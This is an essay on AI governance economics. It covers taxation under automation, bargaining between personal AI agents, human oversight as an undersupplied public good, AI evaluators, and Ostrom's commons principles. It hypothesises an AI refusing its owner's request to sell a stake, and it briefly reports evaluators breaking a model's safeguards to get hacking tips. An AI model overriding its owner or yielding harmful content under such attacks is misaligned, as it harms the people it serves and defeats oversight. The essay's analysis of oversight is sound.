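But someone has to choose among the efficient outcomes, and each of the town's 110 residents might well prefer a different one. The town therefore still has to combine conflicting preferences, a problem the market seemed to avoid. Someone also has to collect the money. The theorem calls for *lump-sum* transfers, which depend on nothing that people can change. Stiglitz explains that governments don't know enough to decide who should pay these, so they tax things they can observe, such as income, and people adjust their behavior to pay less. A faithful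 AI would help its owner make those adjustments.

One way to avoid a tax on capital is to move the capital abroad. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If capital earns 5 percent a year and the investor puts all the proceeds into the other country, the investor will have twice as much there as in the first country after around a decade. If capital earns 100 percent, as it might in a fully automated economy, this takes a year. They conclude that countries would have to coordinate their taxes on capital, and hope that AIs will make such agreements easier to monitor and enforce.

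There is no consensus on what to tax. Taxes on wages won't be enough, because the most they can raise, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share approaches 100 percent. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), who show this, favor taxing consumption. Trammell and Patel want a progressive tax on capital, but Albrecht replies that while people still work, such a tax would reduce investment and so hurt workers. Growiec and colleagues think a tax on the use of AI models could reduce inequality for a while but would eventually become irrelevant, as income shifts from software to hardware. They would rather either fund a basic income for everyone by taxing capital, including computers and robots, or give everyone a stake in the capital itself.

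These last two schemes could pay the nurse the same amount but give her different amounts of influence. If she receives a monthly payment, the owners still decide what their machines do, and a new government can stop the payments. If she owns part of the capital, she may have a vote on how firms use it. Trammell and Patel argue that only redistributing capital itself keeps "real power" widely spread. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these stakes, or the scheme would stop reducing inequality. The nurse's AI would then have to refuse to sell her stake even if she asked, so people would protect their common influence by limiting what each of them controls.

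People may also be unable to obtain any transfers once the state no longer needs their taxes, which is the danger Kulveit and colleagues see. Trammell and Patel are more hopeful. They think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because high taxes will no longer discourage hard work and people see income from inherited capital as less deserved. They also suggest that people can have power through their ability to cause destruction, even if nobody needs their labor. They compare this with physical fitness, which people used to get from work and now have to maintain by going to the gym.

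Perhaps people could keep political power by deliberate effort in the same way, but relying on the ability to cause destruction seems dangerous. Workers would be safer if they secured the transfers early, while employers still needed their labor and the state still depended on taxing their wages.

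## Bargaining between personal AI agents

The first welfare theorem assumes no externalities, so it doesn't guarantee an efficient outcome when a factory's smoke harms its neighbors. But the neighbors could pay the factory to stop polluting. If personal AIs made such deals easy enough to reach, people might settle many of their shared problems without voting on them.

### The Coase theorem

Suppose a factory gains 100 a year from polluting, and each of its 15 neighbors loses 10. The damage comes to 150, so the factory and its neighbors would together be 50 better off without the pollution.

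If the neighbors have a right to clean air, the factory needs their permission to pollute. They would want at least 150 for it, which is more than the 100 the factory would gain, so the air stays clean. If the factory has a right to pollute, the neighbors can offer it 120 to stop, or 8 each. The factory would rather take 120 than gain 100 from polluting, and each neighbor would rather pay 8 than lose 10.

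| Who holds the right | Pollution | Factory gets | Each neighbor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors | No | 0 | 0 |
| Factory, without a deal | Yes | 100 | −10 |
| Factory, with a deal | No | 120 | −8 |

The economist Ronald Coase made this argument in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960). Under what is now called the *Coase theorem*, if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will reach a Pareto-efficient agreement whoever holds the rights at the start, and the rights only determine who pays. In "The Coase Theorem at Sixty," Medema (2020) ranks the theorem among the most influential and controversial ideas in postwar economics, discusses the ambiguity around it, and develops a version that is valid as economic logic.

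The claim that rights affect only who pays assumes that people can afford to pay. If each neighbor has only 5 to spare, they can raise only 75, and a factory with a right to pollute will keep polluting, even though it would have had to stop if the neighbors had held the right.

Bargaining also has *transaction costs*, the costs of finding the parties to an agreement, negotiating it and enforcing it. If taking part costs each neighbor 4 in time and lawyers' fees, the total of 60 is more than the 50 that a deal is worth, so there won't be one. Coase used the case without transaction costs as a benchmark and didn't think real bargaining was free.

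### Krier's proposal

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier argues that AI could bring the world much closer to that benchmark. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He accepts Greenwald and Stiglitz's finding that externalities are nearly everywhere, but he would rather let people bargain over them than leave them to regulators, who can't know what each person wants. In his view, governments make crude rules for everyone because millions of people have had no affordable way to find each other, state their terms and make a deal. He thinks a personal AI could do all of that in a moment for a few cents.

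In one of his examples, a child with asthma lives on a street that delivery trucks use. The family's AI broadcasts a high price for letting diesel fumes in, and a truck's AI decides whether to pay the residents or take another route. If a neighbor goes into labor, everyone's AI drops its price at once to clear the way to the hospital. A ban on trucks would treat trivial and essential trips alike, and a city council might take five years to revise it.

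The proposal's greatest attraction may be that it would let people who are too scattered to organize bargain together. When a factory wants to increase its emissions, the AIs of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price. Krier anticipates the complaint that the rich would buy whatever they liked, and suggests public funding for poor people's AIs, as with public defenders, and equal votes instead of payments on matters such as a neighborhood's character.

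Bargains like these could in principle solve the delegation game with 100 firms. In the version where outsiders bear 8 of the 10 units of damage, the firms together gain 1 unit from each delegation. The outsiders' AIs could offer the firms 2 units for each firm that kept its human reviewers, and both groups would be better off.

Others share this hope. Obadia (2026), in a thesis for a research program at the British funding agency ARIA, writes that AI is "collapsing" transaction costs and envisions AI agents as people's "faithful representatives."

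### Trials of negotiating agents

AIs can already make simple deals between two people. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees told a Claude model what they wanted to sell and buy, and each got a budget of $100. In December 2025 their agents advertised goods, haggled and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, without consulting their owners. The employees then exchanged the actual goods. One man's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned, but people said they were broadly satisfied with how their agents had represented them.

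Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. It sold one broken bicycle for $65, while the weaker model got $38 for it from the same buyer. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. If owners can't tell that their AI is getting them poor terms, they have no reason to demand a better one. Anthropic describes the trial as a pilot with volunteers. The trial also tested only the easiest case, in which two colleagues trade belongings and nobody else is affected.

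Agents had more trouble trading when many deals depended on one another. In *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, Rohit and Imas gave each agent one good and had it seek a different one by barter. Pairs of agents traded easily, but with 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half of the trades succeeded. Twelve agents form 66 possible pairs, and an agent that has what you want may not want what you have.

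A central planner helped only slightly, and letting agents issue IOUs didn't help much either. The agents never began to use the IOUs as money, although they said in conversation that money would be a good idea. When the researchers added money and an exchange for bids and offers, every trade succeeded, and the work grew only in proportion to the number of agents.

Rohit and Imas conclude that agents still need "top-down institutions" to trade efficiently. In this case, these were a currency and a marketplace, which a private company could provide. The planner's failure may also be due more to the models than to planning itself. If no two agents want the same good, a short program could find all the swaps from a list of what each agent has and wants. The post doesn't name the models or give the number of runs, so it is hard to tell whether better agents would still fail.

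### Holdouts

Even perfect negotiators can fail if a deal needs everyone's consent. Suppose a developer would pay up to 90 to put up an ugly building next to three homes. Two of the owners would accept 10 each and the third would accept 40. A deal is possible because these amounts total only 60. But each owner can block it, so each has a reason to demand most of the remaining 30. If two of them hold out for an additional 20 each, the total reaches 100 and the developer leaves.

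Krier's remedy is a bargaining club. Each owner's AI privately enters the lowest price its owner would accept, and software combines these into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that nobody gains by exaggerating because everyone receives the same price, but this is true only if an owner's number can't affect that price. If the club asks for 40 each because the third owner won't accept less, she sets the price and can inflate it. Even if she is honest, the club will ask for 120 in total and lose the deal. If the developer instead makes a fixed offer of 30 each, nobody has a reason to lie, but the third owner will refuse.

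He would also charge people a fee for naming extreme prices. Someone who claimed her home was worth $10 million in order to block a development would have to pay tax on that amount. A coalition that vetoed a project would have to compensate people who lost by the veto, such as renters who needed the new apartments. These charges would make stonewalling expensive. But an owner who stays out of the club keeps her veto for free, so the charges would probably have to be compulsory. Someone who asked for $10 million because she loved her view would also have to pay.

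AI could make some holdouts more stubborn. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that standard models of bargaining assume people want to finish because their time is scarce. An AI's time is much less scarce, so it can negotiate for much longer. It could start haggling over a summer rental 18 months ahead, or wait a year for a developer to give in.

### Private information

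A deal between only two parties can fail too, if neither knows what it is worth to the other. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered one seller and one buyer who each know only their own valuation of an object. If it is uncertain whether the buyer values the object more, no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

- the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more;
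- each party does best by being honest, given that the other is;
- neither expects to lose by taking part;
- no outsider subsidizes the trade.

For example, suppose the buyer's and seller's valuations are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Under the best possible procedure, they trade only if the buyer's valuation is at least 25 higher than the seller's. They miss 44 percent of the trades that would have benefited both, but these are the least valuable trades, so they lose about 16 percent of the possible gains.

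*Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) credits this theorem with establishing private information as a fundamental transaction cost. Faster computers won't remove this cost, because each AI is loyal to its owner and keeps the owner's secrets. A factory that gains 100 from polluting would like its neighbors to think it gains 140, and its AI will at least not correct them. Krier mentions protecting privacy with *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The factory's AI might use one to prove what its accounts show, but a neighbor's AI couldn't prove how much its owner minds the smell this way, because no accounts record it.

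Private information is more likely to block deals with small or doubtful gains than to stop people from preventing an obvious disaster. If everyone knows that the factory gains between 80 and 120 and that the neighbors lose 150, the neighbors can pay the factory 130 to stop, and both sides are better off whatever the factory's exact gain is. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that trading at a fixed price loses at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median valuation. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2015) drops the assumption that an extra dollar is worth the same to people whatever else they have, and finds that fully efficient trade is then usually possible if private information doesn't affect people's preferences too strongly.

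### Staying out of the agreement

Some people demand too much in return for their consent, and others may prefer not to take part at all. *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (Dixit and Olson, 1997) argues that if agreements are really voluntary, people first decide whether to join the negotiations, and only those who join bargain.

Suppose the factory has the right to pollute and will stop for 100, which the neighbors who join will share equally. They will pay if there are at least 10 of them. Compared with letting the pollution continue, one neighbor's gain is:

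| Other neighbors who join | She joins | She stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 14 | 3.3 | 10 |

Staying out is never worse for her and is sometimes much better. If joining costs even a cent, she should stay out whatever the others do. All 15 neighbors face the same choice, so the pollution continues.

The result is sensitive to the numbers. If each neighbor lost 10.50 instead of 10, a group of exactly 10 could gain 0.50 each. The group would hold together as long as joining cost less than that, because the deal would collapse if anyone left. But each neighbor would rather be one of the five who get clean air without paying. In their own model of a public good, Dixit and Olson find outcomes ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and the efficient one disappears with even very small transaction costs. This is a difficulty for Krier's argument,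 since AIs could make these costs tiny but not zero. Dixit and Olson outline a remedy that involves a kind of coercion.

AIs might have a better remedy. Each neighbor's AI could sign a contract that takes effect only if all 15 sign, so anyone who refused would have to live with the smoke. But if one neighbor refuses, the other 14 could still gain 40 by making a deal without her, and she may expect them to do so. The contract works only if the other 14 AIs can commit to refusing any deal without her. AIs may become better than people at making such commitments, but her AI could also commit to staying out before the others commit.

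*Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (2016) reports a laboratory experiment in which groups of people fell short of full efficiency, but by less than Dixit and Olson's model implied, particularly when there were more players. Letting players talk beforehand made little difference. That suggests AIs would need to do more than make communication easier, though they may not behave as people did.

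The number of parties also matters in theory. Paltseva and Ellingsen, in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, find that negotiations between two players are efficient in their model, but that with more than two players and voluntary participation, some situations have only inefficient outcomes. We can therefore infer little about a coalition of 10,000 residents from the success of Project Deal.

If the neighbors held the right to clean air, they wouldn't have to raise any money, so none of them could leave the others to pay. But a factory that wanted to pollute would need everyone's permission, and each neighbor could hold out. Whoever assigns the right therefore also chooses which obstacle the bargainers will face. *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining* (Segal and Whinston, 2013) studies how starting rights affect the efficiency of bargaining.

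### Costs that cheap bargaining creates

Some transaction costs are useful. When a job application took an evening to write, it showed that the applicant was interested. Shahidi and colleagues describe how AI-written applications flood employers and make it harder to find the right person, much as AI-written comments can overwhelm a public agency. They also expect sellers to hide their real prices in more sophisticated ways, because AIs are so good at comparing prices. One person can also use AI to pose as many people, so if a factory paid compensation to each of 10,000 residents, some of the payments might go to fake identities.

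Platforms could respond by charging for each post or application. Cloudflare, which manages website traffic, already lets website owners charge AI agents for visits. Checking that each agent represents a different human is harder. One existing system scans people's irises, but it would need mass adoption to make much difference. Shahidi and colleagues conclude that even if each person has good reason to use an agent, the overall result may be worse than it could be. They say the result will depend on "collective choices" about agents, markets and regulation.

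Choosing an AI can become a collective action problem. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz imagine two parties who each pick an AI to negotiate a contract. Better models make the deal more valuable but cost more, and the second party can also buy a tool that improves its bargaining position. Each party does best with a cheaper model whatever the other does, and the second also does best with the tool. They end up with payoffs of 3.90 each, but would have had 3.91 and 4.23 with better models and no tool.

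In an analysis of recorded results of bargaining between 13 real models, total welfare rose by about 11 percent when a platform limited both sides to Google's Gemini models, but only if the platform also banned one of them. Recommending pairs of models and paying people to follow the advice raised welfare by about 30 percent. The gains depend on a mediator that knows which choices are good for everyone and wants people to make them.

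### Rights, courts and catastrophes

Krier still relies on government to set the rights people bargain over. Before anyone can negotiate over noise, for example, there has to be a rule about whether people start with a right to make it or a right to quiet. He calls this "a constitutional choice, not a technicality," partly because a poor farmer may sell a right cheaply to get cash. He would start from existing law and leave changes to democratic politics. He considers today's democratic institutions slow and captured by special interests, but thinks AIs could improve them by telling governments what citizens want and by watching for corruption.

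Krier also wants the state to enforce contracts. If a delivery company's agent agrees to pay for driving a truck down a street and the company then refuses, a court has to make it pay. He also wants the state to forbid agents from taking some actions at any price, because nobody can bargain with a terrorist who wants to release a pathogen, and no payment would compensate people for a technology that let one person destroy civilization.

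To assign rights, enforce contracts and set limits, people have to make decisions together and have a state that carries them out. The proposal therefore presupposes some collective control, but it isn't circular, because bargaining can extend that control. A city with a working council and courts could use personal AIs to settle thousands of disputes that the council would never have time for, so its people would control more than they did before. At the level of humanity, existing collective control is weak, since no court can force a powerful state to keep an agreement about AI.

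Existing rights would also put many people in a poor position to bargain over delegation. Where the law lets a hospital replace its schedulers with AI, anyone who objects has to pay the hospital not to. The nurses may value human control of the rosters a great deal, but they would have to pay for it out of wages that are under the same pressure. They could end up like the neighbors who had 5 each to spend. A law requiring the staff's consent would reverse their positions, but the nurses can't get such a law through this bargaining.

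### Promises by those in power

The political version of the Coase theorem holds that without transaction costs, people will agree on efficient policies however power is distributed. The economist Daron Acemoglu objected that rulers can't bind themselves. The state is supposed to enforce everyone else's contracts, but no outside authority can make its rulers keep a promise.

In the town example, ten owners acquired AIs that could do all the workers' jobs. Before automating, the owners might promise the 100 workers a tenth of the owners' income forever in return for accepting the machines. Both sides would gain, and their AIs could draft the contract in a second. But once the machines are running, the owners no longer need the workers, and if the owners also control the government, they can stop paying. Workers who foresee this will resist automation, even though it could have made everyone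 richer.

Krier calls this problem "tricky" and gives two replies. First, when AIs record every price and payment in public, people can see theft and bribery, which makes both politically riskier. Second, AIs should help enforce accountability by auditing spending, looking for signs of corruption and resolving disputes. Both measures would help where voters or courts can still punish a government, but they would do little against rulers who don't need anyone's votes, taxes or labor. Such rulers could stop paying workers even if the public record showed it.

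However, access to political bargaining might become more equal. Holcombe argues that an elite makes public policy because its members can bargain with each other easily, while high transaction costs shut out everyone else. Personal AIs could bring many more people into those negotiations, but the newcomers would still need something to offer and promises they could rely on.

*The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory test, supports Acemoglu's concern about commitment. Groups reached better outcomes when players had more ways to commit, including when they first had to redistribute political power. The town's owners might therefore make their promise credible by first giving the workers some of the machines and a real share in the government.

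## Human oversight as an undersupplied public good

A deal about AI is worth little unless somebody can tell whether the parties are keeping it. If residents paid a hospital to keep using human reviewers for its rosters, someone would have to check now and then that the reviewers were still reading the rosters. Checking matters even without a deal, because a group can't reverse a bad course it hasn't noticed.

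A society's *collective oversight capacity* is its ability to find out what AI systems are doing and to change it. It has five main parts:

- people who understand the systems well enough to judge them;
- evaluators who don't work for the developer or owner of an AI;
- regulators with legal access to models and records;
- shared records of what has gone wrong;
- the practical ability to stop or reverse a deployment, which for a hospital includes having enough trained schedulers to manage without the AI.

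### Private and public benefits of checking

Some oversight pays for itself. The hospital will check its roster AI because a ward without a night nurse costs it money and reputation. Other kinds mostly help people who didn't pay for them:

| Part of oversight | What the party paying for it gains | What everyone else gains |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on one's own AI | Fewer costly mistakes | Fewer accidents that hurt outsiders |
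| Training people | Skilled staff, until they leave | A pool of experts that regulators can hire from |
| Outside evaluation | Trust from customers and recruits | Published findings and test methods |
| Incident records | Little, and some embarrassment | Warnings that anyone can use |
| Power to stop a deployment | Little | Protection from harm |

Only part of human oversight is a public good in the strict sense. Evaluators' time is an ordinary scarce resource, because an evaluator who spends a day at one company can't spend it at another. But once evaluators publish a good test, any number of people can use it without leaving less for others.

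### Samuelson's condition

A café should make another sandwich if some customer values it at more than it costs. Only one person eats the sandwich, but everyone can use the same published test, so we have to add up what it is worth to all of them. The economist Paul Samuelson gave the general rule in 1954. If vᵢ(q) is what the q-th unit of a public good is worth to person i, and each unit costs c, the efficient amount is the q at which

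v₁(q) + v₂(q) + … + vₙ(q) = c

Suppose that 100 actors, such as firms and ministries, each value the q-th unit of oversight at 2/q, and that a unit costs 10. Together they value it at 200/q, which equals the cost when q is 20, so the efficient amount is 20 units. But an actor that decides alone compares the cost with its own benefit, and 2/q equals 10 when q is 0.2. Once somebody has paid for 0.2 units, nobody will add more, so the group ends up with 1 percent of the efficient amount. If the actors raised the supply from 0.2 to 20 units and split the bill equally, each would pay 1.98 and receive about 9.2 in benefits. As in the delegation game, faithful AI advisers wouldn't prevent the shortfall if each actor cared only about its own benefit.

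The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a group can do better if one member has a large enough stake to pay alone. Suppose one of the 100 actors values the q-th unit at 50/q instead of 2/q:

| Group | Efficient amount | Voluntary amount |
|---|---|---|
| 100 equal actors | 20 | 0.2 |
| 200 equal actors | 40 | 0.2 |
| 99 equal actors and one large one | 24.8 | 5 |

The large actor buys 5 units and the other 99 buy none. This is only a fifth of the efficient amount, but 25 times what equal actors would provide. Such an actor might be a company that would lose everything in a disaster, or a government with many AI companies on its territory.

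Olson also thought that larger groups generally do worse than small ones. The sociologist Pamela Oliver replies in *Paradox of group size* that larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors. She points out that women and Black Americans have produced much larger movements in the United States than small constituencies. The table partly supports her, since doubling the number of equal actors doesn't reduce the amount they provide, although it widens the gap between that amount and the efficient one. A larger group is also more likely to include an actor with a very large stake.

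### Weakest links and best shots

The analysis so far assumes that a unit of oversight counts the same whoever provides it. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other possibilities. With a *weakest-link* good, the smallest contribution determines what everyone gets, as when a group walks at the pace of its slowest member. With a *best-shot* good, only the largest contribution counts, as in the search for a cure. The paper shows that undersupply tends to be much milder for weakest-link goods and worse for best-shot goods. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer) reports laboratory results that strongly confirm this.

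Weakest-link goods do better because an actor that stops early lowers the level for everyone, including itself. Suppose each of the 100 actors has to inspect its own systems, at a cost of 0.1 per unit, and all of them are only as safe as the least careful one. Each is willing to continue until the value it gets from the q-th unit, 2/q, falls to 0.1, which gives the efficient 20 units. But it will do so only if it expects the other 99 to do the same, because its extra inspections are wasted if anyone does less. If a single actor values the q-th unit at only 0.2/q, it will stop at 2 units and keep everyone else at that level.

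Oversight includes public goods of each kind. Incident reports add up, since every report can reveal something new. Inventing a test that shows whether a model is hiding its abilities is a best-shot problem, because everyone can use the best test. Applying the test is closer to a weakest-link problem if one badly checked model can do damage everywhere. The theory therefore suggests that research on new tests will be underfunded, and that the safety of routine releases will depend on the developer that cares least about it.

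### Losing the people who can check

Even a well-funded society could run out of people able to check AI's work, because people learn to judge a kind of work largely by doing it. Suppose a region's hospitals have stopped training human schedulers, and 5 percent of the remaining schedulers retire each year. After ten years about 60 percent will be left, and many of them will be out of practice.

Programming shows what can happen when AI produces far more work than people used to. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of accepted code changes per engineer within a year. Programmers submit each change as a *pull request*, which colleagues normally review before it goes into the product. By April 2026 the company had reached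 its goal, and it attributed about 90 percent of pull requests to AI.

The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. Automated reviewers took over much of the work:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
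| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer went on commenting on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without writing anything.

The share of pull requests that the company merged into its code fell slightly, from 91 to 85 percent, as did the share of changes that undid earlier ones. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss many defects and don't show how easy the code will be to maintain. The merge rate is particularly weak evidence because more lenient review would raise it.

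Free-riding can't explain why people at this company read less of the code, because the company was checking its own product and would have borne the consequences of its own failures. Human review had become scarce compared with automated review. If the automated reviews were as good as human ones, the company lost nothing as a business. But when programmers approve code they haven't studied, fewer people can explain it to a regulator or repair it without AI.

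Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that 79 percent of the accepted pull requests that people had made with AI received no outside review or comment. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that in the median project, almost no pull requests went in without review, and the share of agents' pull requests that skipped it was falling. Projects that did skip reviews seemed to decide based on risk, skipping them for 69 percent of agents' changes to tests but 25 percent of their bug fixes. The results may differ partly because the second study gave each project equal weight, while a count of all pull requests depends more on the busiest projects.

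AI developers may be paying less attention to their own code too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 AI organizations. Human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines than they used to, both on code written by people and on code written by AI. AI-made pull requests typically had a review rate 8.1 percentage points lower than others, but the gap disappeared when the study weighted results by contributor.

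### Public institutes

The best-funded public evaluator is the UK government's AI Security Institute, which has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and tests leading models before their release. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. In one case its staff broke through the safeguards of a new ChatGPT model in about six hours and got hacking tips from it.

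The institute can't order companies to fix anything, and it has trouble competing for staff. Apart from senior leaders, its employees can earn at most £145,000 a year, and many of them gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies. The institute also shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, which means this research isn't a public good.

In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the institute (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The same budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents (Professional Security, *Budget comments*, 2026). Industry will supply some of the new capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic will give a national program on AI and biological threats up to £200 million in model credits and access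 (techUK, *Budget Bytes*, 2026).

The US counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The White House had asked the center's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that politics could now affect the center's findings, while others think the new arrangement could bring it more prominence and money.

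Olson's theory can still account for this, even though the United States is much richer and has most of the leading AI companies, because it depends on how much an actor values the good. The US government may value public oversight less or expect the companies to provide it. Congress could still change this. In June a House committee approved a bill to establish the center in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), and in late November its supporters still hoped to pass it before the new Congress met in January.

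### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI made promises about outside evaluators, and Anthropic was the first to act on them. In October it gave people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see the evidence and tell the public what they conclude.

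Anthropic has given six METR researchers company laptops and office space, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can ask METR to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

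OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. A month earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three employees who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Either way, evaluators learn less if employees are afraid to talk to them.

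Funding is another difficulty. Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture directly as an evaluator, although the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators opposed such commercial ties in an open letter. Some nonprofits plan to use their own funds instead, which keeps them independent of the company but means they must find donors to pay for a public good.

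Companies will tend to disclose information only when the benefit to them justifies the expense or embarrassment, even though the finding they least want published may be the most valuable to the public.

### Legal powers to inspect and stop

The usual remedy for an undersupplied public good is to require everyone to contribute. The White House accord of September is voluntary, and ABC News reported that by November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance. Audit laws such as Illinois's SB 315 impose a legal duty, which a developer can't decline when the audit becomes inconvenient.

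The European Union has gone further, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require providers to restrict or withdraw them. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On paper, this covers the two parts of oversight that companies have least reason to supply: access for a regulator and the power to stop a deployment. In practice, its effect will depend on whether the Commission can hire people who understand what they are inspecting.

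US legislators are considering similar duties. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would expand reporting of safety incidents and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. A business group also wants the government to have authority to halt deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November but haven't settled on an AI policy.

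### Could AI make oversight cheap?

AI might solve the shortage of oversight that it causes. If AI reviewers cut the cost of a unit of oversight from 10 to 0.1, each of the 100 equal actors would find it worthwhile to pay for more until the total, q, reached 20. The group would then have the amount that was efficient at the old cost, without needing any agreement. The efficient amount would also rise, to 2,000, but someone who thinks 20 units are enough to prevent a disaster needn't mind the gap. The software company's results stayed fairly stable after automated reviewers took over, which offers some support for this hope. Faithful AI would strengthen it, because an inspector could trust her own AI to report its findings honestly.

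The saving would help less if AI also created 100 times as much work to check. An AI reviewer helps only if it catches mistakes that the AI author misses. If each misses one error in ten, and their misses are unrelated, one error in a hundred gets past both. If they are copies of the same model and miss the same errors, one in ten could still get past both. This can happen even if both copies are faithful and trying their best.

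Good tests may also remain expensive. The AI Security Institute warned in July that low-budget tests can understate what models can do in cyberattacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A wealthy developer could therefore know much more about its model than an outside evaluator with a small computing budget.

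Making records easier to analyze doesn't give anyone access to them either. An inspector's AI can't examine records that a company keeps secret. The nurse's AI might be able to read every hospital's rosters in an evening and find that no hospital could still cope without AI. But somebody would first have to make the hospitals open their records, and somebody would then have to pay them to train schedulers again.

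## What commons research says about governing delegation

Getting neighbors to pay for something they all depend on, and checking that they do, is an old problem. Hardin saw two solutions, private ownership and state coercion. Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 2009, studied communities that had managed without either, some for centuries. Her essay *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* refers to an "extraordinary number" of field studies in which local groups devised their own arrangements, but adds that other groups never solved the problem.

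### A pasture, a river and two forests

The Swiss village of Törbel restricts access to the summer pastures above it, unlike Hardin's imaginary pasture, which was open to anyone. Under a rule from 1517, villagers may send up only as many cows as they can feed through the winter. The cows go up all at once, which makes them easy to count, and a local official fines anyone who breaks the rules. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the commons*, reports that tight controls have kept the land productive for centuries.

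Farmers near Valencia, Spain, share a river that runs low in some years and floods in others. In 1435, 84 of them met to settle who had a right to water from two canals, how to share it in bad years, who would maintain the canals and what fines rule-breakers would pay. Seven of the area's canals now each have a community of irrigators, and each irrigated field is entitled to water in proportion to its size. Every two or three years, the farmers on a canal elect a *syndic*, who must farm land on that canal. He allocates water during shortages, levies fines and usually has a few guards.

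On Thursday mornings the syndics sit as a court outside Valencia's cathedral. They hear disputes in front of onlookers, without lawyers, and decide on the spot. The syndic whose canal is involved takes no part in the decision. The syndics can meet again afterward to coordinate the canals, for example when the river is low. Ostrom describes fights between neighboring farmers, between farmers and their own officials, and between upstream and downstream groups.

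*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) contrasts two forests in Nepal, one of which shows how such arrangements can go wrong. At Jylachitti, households paid two guards themselves and supervised their work. At Dhulikhel, the municipality banned people from taking anything from the forest, although villagers had always gathered leaf litter and fallen twigs. Local authorities paid the guards, and villagers had no part in supervising them. Few people there obeyed the rules, and by the end of the study overcutting was becoming a problem.

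### Eight principles and their tests

Ostrom found no single set of rules that worked everywhere. Instead, she proposed eight principles that long-lasting institutions tend to share. Cox and colleagues looked for them in 91 later studies, which included 77 detailed cases. They split three of the principles into two parts. From their counts, one can work out how often communities succeeded with and without each part:

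| Principle | Success where present | Success where absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | 79% | 8% |
| 1b. The resource has clear boundaries | 71% | 36% |
| 2a. Rules fit local conditions | 80% | 0% |
| 2b. Users benefit in proportion to what they contribute | 92% | 10% |
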